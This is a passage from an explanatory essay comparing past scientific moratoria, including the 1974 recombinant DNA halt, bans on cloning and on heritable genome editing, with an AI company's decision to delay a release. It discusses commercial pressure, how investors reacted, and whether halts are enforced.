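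Commercial stakes also differ. Berg wrote that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas Quartz notes that most AI researchers work for companies. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a colleague, but an AI company that waits as long could lose its position in a very large market. Hardly anyone stands to make money from cloning children, so banning it costs businesses little. If values-based halts have mostly covered things that few people wanted to sell, they would have lasted longer than other halts even if they had been based on safety.

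Investors may not punish a company for waiting. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. The blog Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

Finally, a halt can remain in force without stopping anyone. The United Nations declaration has never been withdrawn, but governments that voted against it could ignore it. The expert statements against heritable genome editing did not stop He Jiankui in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year for practicing medicine illegally. The seven-month halt of 1974, which scientists generally respected, may have been more effective than some prohibitions that have lasted decades.
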